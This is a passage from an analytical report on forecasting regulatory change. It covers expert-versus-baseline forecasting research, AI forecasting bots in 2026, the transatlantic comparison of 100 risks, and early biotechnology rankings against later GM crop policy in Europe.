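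Watching for triggers should help forecasters predict when a stance will change. In the toy model, a forecaster who knew the pressure was at four units would give a 50% chance of change next year, and one who knew it was at three or fewer would give zero. In practice, nobody has a way to measure the pressure.

The nearest substitute is to track signs of attention to an issue, as in Baumgartner and colleagues' example from American crime policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it as the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which measure rose first, and they chose the episode knowing how it ended. A fair test would also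 count the times when all three rose and no reform followed, because reforms often fail after reaching the agenda.

Nuclear power suggests that a forecaster would do better to follow who has the authority to decide than to wait for a disaster. The events that mattered before 1979 were a procedural court ruling, a new chairman and a reshuffle of committees, none of which would have been a leading news story for long. Disasters also don't determine which way policy moves. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan led some governments to close reactors, while others kept building them.

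### Does a theory that allows any outcome predict anything?

The obvious complaint about punctuated equilibrium is that no outcome could prove it wrong. A stance that holds for thirty years counts as equilibrium, and one that flips tomorrow counts as a punctuation. The complaint is correct for any single country and technology, and Baumgartner and colleagues largely concede it: "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". They also admit that the theory has become vaguer as scholars have stretched it over more subjects.

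The theory does make predictions about large numbers of decisions, and some could have failed. For example, budget changes could have followed a bell curve, but they didn't. The theory also implies that change should be more uneven at the stages of policymaking where action is harder, because friction holds pressure back for longer. Hearings are easier to hold than laws are to pass, and American data show fewer extreme changes in hearings, bills and news coverage than in laws and budgets. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found the same increase in friction along the policy process in the United States, Belgium and Denmark in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*.

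The fat tails in these results mean that a model fitted to quiet years will make big changes look almost impossible, so probabilities very close to 0% or 100% over long periods are usually a mistake. But forecasters can't use the theory to tell whether the hazard for a particular kind of rule is 1% or 10% a year. Over twenty years, those hazards give an 18% and an 88% chance of change.

The figure can't be estimated from the famous cases either. Baumgartner and Jones proposed to study eight issues, among them nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety, and presented the book as an account of how powerful economic interests can be defeated. Such cases are useful for learning how a policy monopoly falls, but not how often. Like a base rate built from announcements of new laws, a hazard rate estimated from them would be too high, because they leave out the industries that kept their friendly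 regulators for fifty years.

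## The view that simple baselines beat experts

Most of the scholars in the last two sections know a few countries very well, though they disagree about why stances change. Other researchers doubt that such knowledge helps much with forecasting. They have compared specialists with very simple rules, such as "nothing will change" or "the past rate will continue", and the rules have usually done at least as well. None of these comparisons dealt with technology regulation, so their relevance here depends on how closely their questions resemble questions about laws.

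### Clinicians against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book that compared two ways of predicting what will happen to patients, students and prisoners. A clinician reads the person's file, perhaps interviews them, and makes a judgement. A statistician puts a few facts from the file, such as test scores or past offences, into a formula based on earlier cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods on the same people. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

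*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and clinicians were clearly better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Formulas do better partly because they treat the same test score the same way every time, while people don't. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 by writing a formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians. Most of the formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated.

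Meehl also described when to ignore the formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes nearly every week, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home. A forecaster of regulation might have similar knowledge, for example that a court has just struck down the law in question. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often, and overrule the formula when it was right.

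### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next (retold in Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Their disagreement made it unclear what their expertise consisted of.

Tetlock spent about two decades testing expert forecasts, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The study collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. For a typical question, the experts gave probabilities to three possible outcomes: no change, more of something (such as economic growth or political freedom), or less of it. Tetlock compared their scores with those of several mechanical rules, which gave every outcome the same probability, used the historical base rate, or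 assumed the recent trend would continue.

On many of the questions, the average expert did little better than a rule that gave every outcome equal probability. Simple extrapolation beat the experts, and formal statistical models of each trend did better still. Specialists were no more accurate about their own region than experts in other fields. Both groups beat Berkeley undergraduates, so some knowledge helps, but the benefit levels off quickly.

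Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions ("foxes") were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory ("hedgehogs"). Someone who forecast every digital law from a single account of national culture would be a hedgehog. But even the foxes did not beat the statistical models.

The result depends on how far ahead the experts were forecasting. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner explain that the experts did best on questions about the following year, and that their accuracy was close to random guessing by three to five years out. In the experts' defence, most of them had little practice in giving probabilities and rarely found out how well they had done.

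### A model with four variables

The Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA funded, tried to forecast civil wars and the collapse of democracies. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) started from a long list of possible causes, many of them suggested by experts. They ended up with four:

- the type of regime, in five categories;
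- infant mortality compared with the world average;
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries;
- state discrimination against a minority.

The team compared 117 outbreaks of instability with 351 cases of stable countries from the same region and year, using data from two years earlier. The model correctly classified just over 80% of each group. A well-known rival model with ten variables, including mountainous terrain and oil exports, misclassified about 50% more cases. Neural networks, which can fit much more complicated patterns, did not do substantially better than the simple model.

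The team then tested how well an analyst using the model would have forecast from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they re-estimated the weights using only earlier data and ranked every country by risk.

| Model's ranking | Instability followed | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 |
| All others | 3 | 992 |

The model placed 18 of the 21 outbreaks in the riskiest fifth, but only 7% of its warnings came before an outbreak. It was right 81% of the time, while an analyst who always predicted stability would have been right 98% of the time. The model was still useful because a country in the riskiest fifth was about 24 times as likely to become unstable as one outside it. But because outbreaks are rare, a model can be very good at identifying at-risk countries and still barely improve the Brier score, where lower is better. An analyst who had given each group exactly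 its eventual rate would have scored 0.0158, against 0.0166 for giving every country the overall rate.

This wasn't a fully out-of-sample test either. The team estimated the weights from earlier years but chose the four variables using data through 2003. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's predictive power peaked in the decade the team used for the test and was relatively poor in more recent years. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time. A model of regulatory stances would face the same risk, since the features that predicted nuclear policy in 1975 may not predict AI policy.

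Goldstone and colleagues did not test the model against human forecasters, so their result shows only that simple models can beat complicated ones. Slides from the consultancy Parus Analytics put the model's accuracy close to that of the best human forecasters, but the two were tested on different questions.

### Social scientists forecasting a year ahead

Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023) tested experts under favorable conditions in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. They asked teams of social scientists to forecast trends that their field studies, such as political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias. Each team received past data on the trend and predicted its value for each month of the next year. The first tournament began in May 2020 and drew 86 teams. Six months later, 120 teams took part in a second, in which earlier entrants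 could update their forecasts.

On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than a historical average, a straight line through past data or an assumption that the latest value would continue. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The pandemic made forecasting harder for everybody during this period, but the simple rules used no advance information about it either.

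Teams with expertise in the particular trend did better, as did teams that used simpler models and relied on past data. This suggests that knowledge of the subject helps, provided that the expert starts from the baseline.

### Selected and trained forecasters

The best reply to this research came from Tetlock. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. They made three changes to the way people usually forecast:

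1. They randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training, which taught them to look for base rates, among other things. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those without training.
2. They put some volunteers into teams that discussed the questions.
3. At the end of each year they picked the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, and put them to work together.

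IARPA's baseline was the simple average of forecasts from a separate group of volunteers. *Superforecasting* reports that the Good Judgment Project beat it by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which would be very unlikely by luck alone.

The project's supporters often say that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) found that much of this gap probably came from how the project combined its forecasts. The two groups did about equally well when both used a prediction market. The evidence that good amateurs beat specialists is therefore weaker than many people think, although there is strong evidence that they beat ordinary volunteers.

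These findings don't contradict the earlier ones. Tetlock's 284 experts were famous or well placed rather than accurate, and nobody trained them or dropped the worst. The tournament also used different questions, most of which ran for less than a year and had a precise deadline, and forecasters could change their answers as news arrived.

### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have now caught up with selected human forecasters on questions of this kind. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The bots' score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability they gave the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 80% and the bots gave it 72%, the bots score −10.5. The averages below are from *FutureEval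 Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

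Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament ended in "no". Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots include a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". The bots therefore start from something close to a persistence forecast, a simple rule that predicts no change, and adjust it after reading the news.

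The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test by July 2026. The best system ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms, which tend to need more judgement than questions about data series. However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would compare on later questions.

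Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' work, objects to this comparison in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the old forecasts leave out the discussion and updating that make superforecasters accurate. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable, since the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials showed that teams beat individuals. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and rich in data.

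For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, so a simple baseline is to copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, compares this baseline with the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. The best AI system and the superforecasters came closest.

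Results from live contests agree with the benchmarks. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places late in Metaculus's summer 2026 cup. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

Alexander is less sure about conditional questions, such as whether a second country would pass a law if the first one did. AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Companies planning for regulation often ask conditional questions.

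Direct comparisons between AI systems and political specialists are still rare. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares experts' forecasts with those of the Metaculus crowd and three AI companies, but the experts forecast only six events.

### Where the superforecasters missed

Forecasts of AI progress have been an exception to the rule that good generalists beat specialists. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

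For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Todd also counted his own mistakes, such as his 2025 prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but the score had reached 94% by September.

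The specialists did better than the groups they were compared with, but experts can still be far off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Forecasters did well on some shorter-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the same forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

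Most of these misses have the same cause, so they are not independent evidence. Progress sped up after 2024, and Todd explains that his early forecasts assumed something halfway between the faster trend and a return to the old one. Superforecasters may have made the same mistake, since expecting a return to normal usually works well. Caution worked better for the economic forecasts in the same set. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

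Whether that helps forecasters of AI law depends on how fast the law changes. If it keeps pace with the technology, AI specialists should have an advantage because they know sooner what governments will have to respond to. If it moves at the pace of legislatures, the generalist's caution is safer. The evidence on GDP makes the slower pace more plausible, but parliaments can respond to a frightening incident much faster than an economy can reorganise itself.

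### What should carry over to regulation

Suppose a country has no AI law, and the question is whether it will adopt one by the end of next year. This closely resembles the questions in the forecasting tournaments, because the deadline is near, the status quo is obvious and one official document settles the answer. A base rate should therefore be hard to beat, and an average specialist will probably add little to it. Selected forecasters and good AI systems should do somewhat better, mainly by noticing specific facts that justify departing from the base rate, such as a final vote scheduled for March.

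They can't improve the score by much, however. If 4.4% of such countries legislate in a year, forecasting the base rate scores 0.042, so even perfect forecasts would improve the score by only 0.042. If 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved "no", as in the spring tournament, forecasting the base rate would score 0.22, which leaves much more room for skill to improve the score.

The results are a weaker guide to forecasts ten years out. A simple baseline may still be best, but it has to allow for change, since forecasting that today's regulations will hold does badly over long periods.

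There is very little evidence on how well experts, crowds or AI systems forecast at this range. Tetlock's experts were already close to guessing at three to five years. The magazine Asterisk (2026) counted 1,710 policy markets on the two largest prediction market platforms and found most of the money on a few American questions, such as whether the government would shut down. Only about a quarter of all the useful markets in its sample lasted 90 days or more.

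Forecasts on long-range questions are hard to judge. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, wasn't persuaded, arguing that the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters had proved themselves. That conclusion suits his position, but no forecaster has the track record on such questions that would refute it.

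Goldstone and colleagues could fit their model because they had 117 outbreaks to learn from, while there are few binding AI laws, and the EU's counts only once. With so little data, it may be better to weight indicators equally than to estimate a weight for each. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979) that adding up a few sensible indicators with equal weights often predicts new cases about as well as a fitted formula, and sometimes better.

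The small number of cases also makes it hard to tell whether anyone forecasts regulation well. In spring 2026, Metaculus could not determine whether professionals or bots were better, even with 99 well-written questions. Ten forecasts of AI laws are too few to judge a specialist's skill, whether they got eight right or three.

Finally, regulation often lacks the clear outcomes that tournaments depend on. Metaculus writes its questions carefully but still had to cancel 30 of the 327 in its spring tournament. Even a forecast of "no change" can be ambiguous. In Colorado at the start of 2026, it could have meant that the state would keep its broad AI law, which turned out to be wrong, or that companies would stay free of the law's duties, which turned out to be right.

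## A hundred risks compared in Europe and the United States

Famous disputes can't show how often regulation changes, so the best evidence comes from a study that chose its cases at random. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) compares how strictly the two sides regulated 100 risks in each year from 1970 to 2004. Although the study contains no forecasts, its record of outcomes can be used to test Vogel's theory that Europe overtook the United States around 1990 as the stricter regulator, and to estimate how long such a ranking usually lasts.

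### Drawing and scoring the risks

Hammitt and colleagues needed a full list of risks to draw a random sample from, but nobody had listed all the risks that a government might regulate. They compiled one from 403 existing lists, mostly in academic studies of how people perceive danger, which gave them nearly 12,000 entries. They dropped risks from other parts of the world and entries that no government could regulate, such as a friend failing to appreciate a gift, and then merged duplicates. This left 2,878 risks, from which they drew 100. The sample included 17 workplace risks, 13 transport risks and nine in food and agriculture, but only three in energy production.

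The list leans toward American concerns. The team searched only English-language sources, and about 70% of the entries for the two regions concerned the United States alone. A risk that worried only Europeans could easily be missing.

For each risk and year, the team scored +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the two were equal or too hard to compare. They dated rules by enactment and ignored enforcement. For the United States, they used federal rules unless a state had acted earlier or more strictly. For Europe, they used EU rules and also looked for the strictest national ones, starting with countries such as Germany and Sweden.

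Some comparisons had no clear answer. Europe's limit on ozone in the air set a lower concentration than America's but allowed 26 breaches a year instead of one. In such cases the team recorded a tie unless they had a solid reason not to. Two of them scored every risk independently and settled their differences by discussion. They also rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3, so they could give doubtful scores less weight.

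### A small shift toward Europe

Over all the risks and years, the average score was 0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Among the 18 types of risk, the only ones with signs of a real difference were alcohol, tobacco and drugs; recreation; and, without the weights, pollution. The United States was stricter on all three.

The average changed little until about 1990 and then moved toward greater European strictness. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average rose by 0.06 and the unweighted average by 0.12. A rise of 0.12 is equivalent to six risks in a hundred switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones while the rest stayed the same. The team was surprised that the scores moved toward greater American strictness during the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan was president.

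Part of the drift toward Europe may come from how the team collected the data. Old European rules were harder for American researchers to find than old American ones, which would make America look stricter in the 1970s than it was. When the scorers believed a European rule existed but couldn't find it, one recorded a tie and the other scored America as stricter. Their averages differed by about 0.1, roughly as much as the whole unweighted shift. But both scorers' figures drifted toward Europe after 1990, so the direction of the shift doesn't depend on which of them was right.

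The average also hides a lot of movement in both directions.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved toward greater European strictness | 21 |
| Moved toward greater American strictness | 14 |
| Went back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

### How long a ranking lasts

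The ranking of Europe and the United States by strictness never changed for 53 of the 100 risks. The two sides tied in every year on 33 of these, and the same side was always stricter on the other 20. But the 33 ties include 12 risks for which the team found no information about regulation. Without those 12, the ranking never changed for 41 of 88 risks, or 47%.

These shares imply a yearly hazard rate *h*, the chance that a ranking ends in a given year. A ranking that lasted from 1970 to 2004 survived 34 yearly steps. If *h* is constant, (1 − *h*)³⁴ = 0.53 and *h* is 1.9%. Using 0.47 instead gives 2.2%. At 2% a year, a ranking has about an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 67% chance of lasting twenty.

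With a constant hazard of 1.9%, about 34 of 100 rankings should change exactly once in the period and 13 more than once. In the study, 35 moved in one direction and 12 had a mixed history. The comparison is rough, since a ranking that moved in one direction may have done so in two steps, but it gives no sign that the average hides a large group of unstable rankings.

A forecaster who gave every ranking an 82% chance of lasting ten years would expect a Brier score of about 0.15, compared with 0.18 for one who gave every ranking a 100% chance.

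The 2% figure describes a ranking of two jurisdictions, so it can't simply be applied to one country's stance. If Europe and the United States both banned a chemical in the same year, the ranking would stay the same although both stances had changed. The scores also didn't register how much stricter one side was, so the stricter side could tighten its rules repeatedly without changing the scores. Governments therefore probably change their rules at a rate higher than 2%.

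Another reason the figure may be too low for new technologies is that many risks in the sample are old ones, at work or on the roads, where governments had long since settled on an approach. A new technology starts with few rules, so whichever of Europe or the United States writes some first changes the ranking.

### The dispute with Vogel

Wiener and Vogel published competing books on this subject in 2011 and 2012. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues argue in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013) that Vogel generalized from disputes that had attracted attention. In their sample of 100 risks, only five showed a full reversal, with America stricter at first and Europe later. Vogel's chapter on food safety describes reversals, but the food and agriculture risks in the sample followed seven different patterns.

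Where the two books cover the same cases, they mostly agree. Both find Europe stricter since 1990 on genetically modified foods, hormones in beef, toxic chemicals and climate change. They disagree about mad cow disease, where Wiener's group points to tighter American rules on British beef and on blood donations. Vogel left out the blood rules because businesses had not caused the risk. Wiener's group replies that farms, feed companies and blood banks are businesses.

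Vogel (2013), in *A more Sophisticated Understanding of the Politics of Precaution*, answered that the books differ because they examine different cases. Vogel's book covers important risks that companies cause, while the random sample includes crime and terrorism. Wiener's group therefore made a preliminary count of the risks in their sample that companies cause, directly or indirectly, and found at least 80. All five reversals were among them, which raises the share of reversals only to 6%.

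Counting only full reversals is too harsh on Vogel, though. Morag-Levine (2014) points out in *The History of Precaution* that Vogel's book uses "flip-flop" only for risks that America had regulated strictly first. Europe's later lead on climate change still fits Vogel's broader claim, even though neither side had strict rules at the start. Counting all moves, 21 risks moved toward Europe and 14 toward America. That split leans in Vogel's direction, but 35 coin tosses would produce 21 or more heads about 16% of the time.

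The study also gives a minor hazard as much weight as a major one. Vogel suspects that weighting the risks would reveal a larger shift. Wiener's group answers that tobacco and fine particles in the air are arguably the most harmful risks in either book, and that America has been stricter on both since 1990. They add that the 5% or 6% of risks that moved toward Europe would have to be many times more important than all the others. This part of the argument is weak, because 5% or 6% is the net movement. The 21 risks that moved toward Europe would need to outweigh only the 14 that moved the other way. Neither side offered a weighted score.

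Vogel and Hammitt's team also measured different things. In a 2012 article for The Regulatory Review, Vogel compared the rules Europe and the United States issued before 1990 with the rules the EU adopted afterwards. Hammitt and colleagues scored all the rules in force each year, including old ones. If Europe began writing stricter new rules in 1990, the average across all rules would still move slowly. Both could be right, but recent rules matter more to a forecaster who wants to know which side will act on a new risk.

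Wiener's group also rejects one of the causes Vogel gives for the shift, the growing American demand for formal evidence before regulating. American presidents had required economic analysis of new rules since the 1970s and 1980s, and the EU began requiring it in 2001. If such analysis restrains regulators, it should have restrained them in America before 1990 and in Europe more recently, the opposite of what Vogel describes.

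The spread of this analysis from America to Europe is an example of what Wiener calls "hybridization", in which legal systems keep borrowing ideas from each other. Precaution has roots on both sides, since German law had a principle of foresight by the early 1970s and American courts upheld precautionary rules in the same decade. If countries copy each other, a forecaster studying one country also needs to watch what other governments have just enacted.

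Some reviewers still preferred Vogel's account. According to Wiener and colleagues, one of them, Adam Burgess, thought their book had the better evidence but sided with Vogel because precaution seemed central to Europe's character. Wiener and colleagues replied that political language is not the same as policy. Lodge similarly compared food scandals in Denmark, Germany and the United States and found that the direction of public argument only loosely matched what regulators did. This is a reason for forecasters to give little weight to a government's speeches about caution.

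A later comparison supports Wiener's side, though it draws heavily on the group's work and so isn't independent. *Transatlantic Patterns of Risk Regulation* (2017), which the International Risk Governance Council first wrote for the European Parliament, reviewed ten food issues. Europe was stricter on three, including antibiotics for farm animals, and America on four, including trans fats and unpasteurised dairy products. On the remaining three, they converged or were cautious in different ways. America also had tighter limits on air pollution from cars. The council chose these cases because they were prominent, so they can disprove the idea that Europe is always stricter but can't show how often it is.

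Wiener's group has better evidence than Vogel about regulation as a whole. But forecasters are rarely asked about a random risk, and they are usually interested in prominent technologies like those in Vogel's book. However, a dispute often becomes prominent because Europe and the United States disagree, and a forecaster can't know in advance whether they will.

### Does strictness on one risk predict the next?

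The published counts for each pattern are enough to work out where each ranking began and ended, except for the 12 risks with mixed histories, which the table leaves out.

| Position | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Europe stricter | 14 | 25 |
| Equal | 53 | 42 |
| United States stricter | 21 | 21 |

Knowing whether Europe or the United States ended up stricter on one risk does not help a forecaster guess which was stricter on another. Among the 46 risks on which one side was stricter at the end, two picked at random had the same stricter side 49% of the time.

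Of the risks in the study, the 53 on which Europe and the United States were equally strict at the start most resemble new technologies. By the end, Europe was stricter on nine of them, the United States was stricter on 11, and the two were still equal on 33. A forecaster who relied on Europe's reputation for caution would have done slightly worse than chance on the 20 that diverged. But these figures cover the whole period, and that reputation dates mostly from after 1990.

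Knowing whether Europe or the United States is stricter on a risk helps predict which will be stricter on it later. One side was stricter at the start on 35 of the risks in the table. By the end, the same side was still stricter on 20 of them, the two were equally strict on nine, and the other side was stricter on six. Including the omitted mixed cases would probably weaken this pattern somewhat.

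Psychologists have found a similar pattern in individuals. Weber and Ancker's *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe* (2010) reviews evidence that a person who takes risks when gambling doesn't necessarily take them with health, investments or sport. People differ less in how much danger they will accept than in how dangerous they think something is, and history can shape those perceptions. Japanese students, unlike American students, saw nuclear hazards as old and familiar, which researchers linked to the atomic bombings of 1945. A country's experience with a particular danger may therefore be a better guide to how it will regulate than its general attitude to risk, although governments don't always follow public fears.

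Morag-Levine thinks both books gave up on legal tradition too quickly. They measure whether governments act strictly or are required to, but much of the transatlantic conflict has been about whether officials may act while the science is uncertain. Courts in the common-law tradition insist on having the final say, while continental European courts tend to defer to officials. In 1980, for instance, the US Supreme Court ruled that the workplace safety agency had to show a "significant risk" before it could tighten its limit on benzene. *Transatlantic Divergencies in the Regulation of Uncertain Risks* (Leonelli, 2022) likewise contrasts an American approach based on evidence with a European one based on which risks society will accept. If this is right, legal tradition could help predict whether a restriction will survive a court challenge, even if it can't predict which technologies a government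 will restrict.

The comparison of a hundred risks can't settle that question, because Hammitt and colleagues recorded the pattern without testing explanations for it. Wiener's group planned to test explanations by studying a sample of 30 risks in more depth. *Constructing a Collaborative Research Platform*, by Swedlow, Erdal and colleagues, describes a project to test cultural and other theories on the United States, Europe and China.

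Adding China matters because Europe and the United States are both rich and have well-staffed regulators. General strictness might predict a good deal in a comparison between Sweden and a country with barely any regulators, but it predicts almost nothing about whether Europe or the United States will be stricter on the next risk.

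## Biotechnology: did early stances on crops and embryo research last?

Biotechnology is a fairer test than most technologies because people compared countries' rules before the main products reached the market. Farmers first planted GM crops on a large scale in 1996. By then the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress until 1995, had published two international comparisons. Around 2000 the political scientist Robert Paarlberg graded the policies of four developing countries. These comparisons contain few predictions and no probabilities, but a reader can treat each one as a forecast that the stances would last and check it against what happened.

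### Two early rankings

In 1984 OTA compared six countries' guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. In the chapter *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, it ranked the United States as the least restrictive, followed by Switzerland, then France and Britain roughly level, then West Germany, and finally Japan. Japanese companies needed government permission to work with more than 20 litres of culture, and only six had it. OTA expected guidelines to keep loosening and Japan to lift its limit soon. Guidelines did keep loosening, and by 1991 OTA put Japan in the same group as the United States.

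The countries' ranking depended heavily on which rules OTA looked at. The United States had the loosest rules on laboratory research but was slower to approve new drugs than every other country except Japan. OTA wrote that nobody knew "what, if any, kind of special regulation will develop" for releasing modified organisms into the environment, the issue that later decided the fate of GM crops.

Using the laboratory ranking to fill that gap would have given the right prediction for the United States and a badly wrong one for Switzerland. In 2005 Swiss voters imposed a moratorium on growing GM crops, and their parliament has extended it several times. The Swiss guidelines had looked loose in 1984 partly because the government had played no role in them. Swiss politicians had not yet taken a position, so the guidelines were a poor basis for predicting their later decisions.

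The second comparison, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biotechnology in a Global Economy* (1991), sorted countries into three groups. Denmark and Germany had stringent rules written for biotechnology. Australia, Brazil, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States applied existing laws with some restrictions. Italy, Spain, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had no specific rules.

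Seven of these countries belonged to the European Community, so two later events can be used to test the grouping. In June 1999 five governments pledged to block new GM approvals. In 2015 an EU law let each country ban the growing of GM crops that the EU had approved.

| OTA's group in 1991 | Country | Pledged to block approvals, 1999 | Opted out of growing GM crops, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringent | Denmark | Yes | Yes |
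| Stringent | Germany | No | Yes |
| Limited restrictions | France | Yes | Yes |
| Limited restrictions | Netherlands | No | Yes |
| Limited restrictions | Britain | No | Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland only |
| No specific rules | Italy | Yes | Yes |
| No specific rules | Spain | No | No |

The 1999 column has one "yes" from each group. A forecaster certain that only the two stringent countries would block approvals would have been wrong about Germany, France and Italy, for a Brier score of 0.43. Being certain that no country would block them gives the same score, and giving every country a 50% chance gives a better one, 0.25. The 2015 column fits OTA's grouping slightly better, since both stringent countries opted out, compared with three of the other five.

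Italy and Spain show that a country's early lack of rules was a poor guide to its later stance. Neither had rules at first, as both were waiting to copy the European Community's directives. Italy then became one of the main opponents of GM crops, while Spain has grown most of Europe's GM maize.

OTA's assessment was furthest off for France. It reported "little public concern" there, and French scientists could choose whether to notify the authorities of a planned release. France has since banned the growing of GM maize.

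The label "stringent" also oversimplifies the German case. In 1989 a court in the state of Hesse stopped the company Hoechst from making insulin with modified bacteria because no law expressly allowed genetic engineering. Companies welcomed the strict 1990 law because it let them build, and five firms got permission to run production facilities within months. Parliament loosened the law in 1993. A 1998 workshop on German biotechnology, which led to the papers in Feldman, Ronzio and colleagues (2011), was titled "Reversal of Fortune?". A forecast in 1990 that Germany would stay strict would have failed for factories within three years, though it would have done well for crops.

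OTA recorded two predictions about particular countries. It thought Denmark's rules might in practice become no more severe than its neighbours', since the government had eased them in 1989 and allowed trials of modified sugar beet. This came true, but unexpectedly, because several neighbours became as strict as Denmark. OTA also reported that some observers expected the Pacific Rim countries to follow Japan and write biotechnology rules. The observers gave no date, and South Korea passed such a law in 2001.

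### Europe stops approving GM crops

Under the Community's 1990 directive, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop applied in one member state. If other states objected, the decision went to a committee of national representatives and then to ministers. OTA reported that industry officials feared one country could delay a product across the Community by forcing lengthy reviews.

Worries about national objections proved justified, but for several years the objections did not stop EU approvals. Between 1992 and 1998 the EU approved three kinds of oilseed rape, four of maize and one of soya. Biotechnology companies still hoped that the review of the directive would bring looser rules. American farmers planted maize varieties that the EU had not yet approved, and mostly did not separate them from the rest of the harvest. This suggests that they expected approval, although some may have found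 separation too expensive. Then approvals stopped, and the United States lost almost all its maize exports to the EU.

The halt, known as the de facto moratorium, had no legal basis. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg pledged to block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. A proposal needed 62 of the 87 votes in the Council, where national ministers meet, so 26 votes were enough to stop it. The five countries had 30. France and Italy had ten each, so the group needed both to block a proposal. The forecast therefore depended on two countries that OTA had not considered strict.

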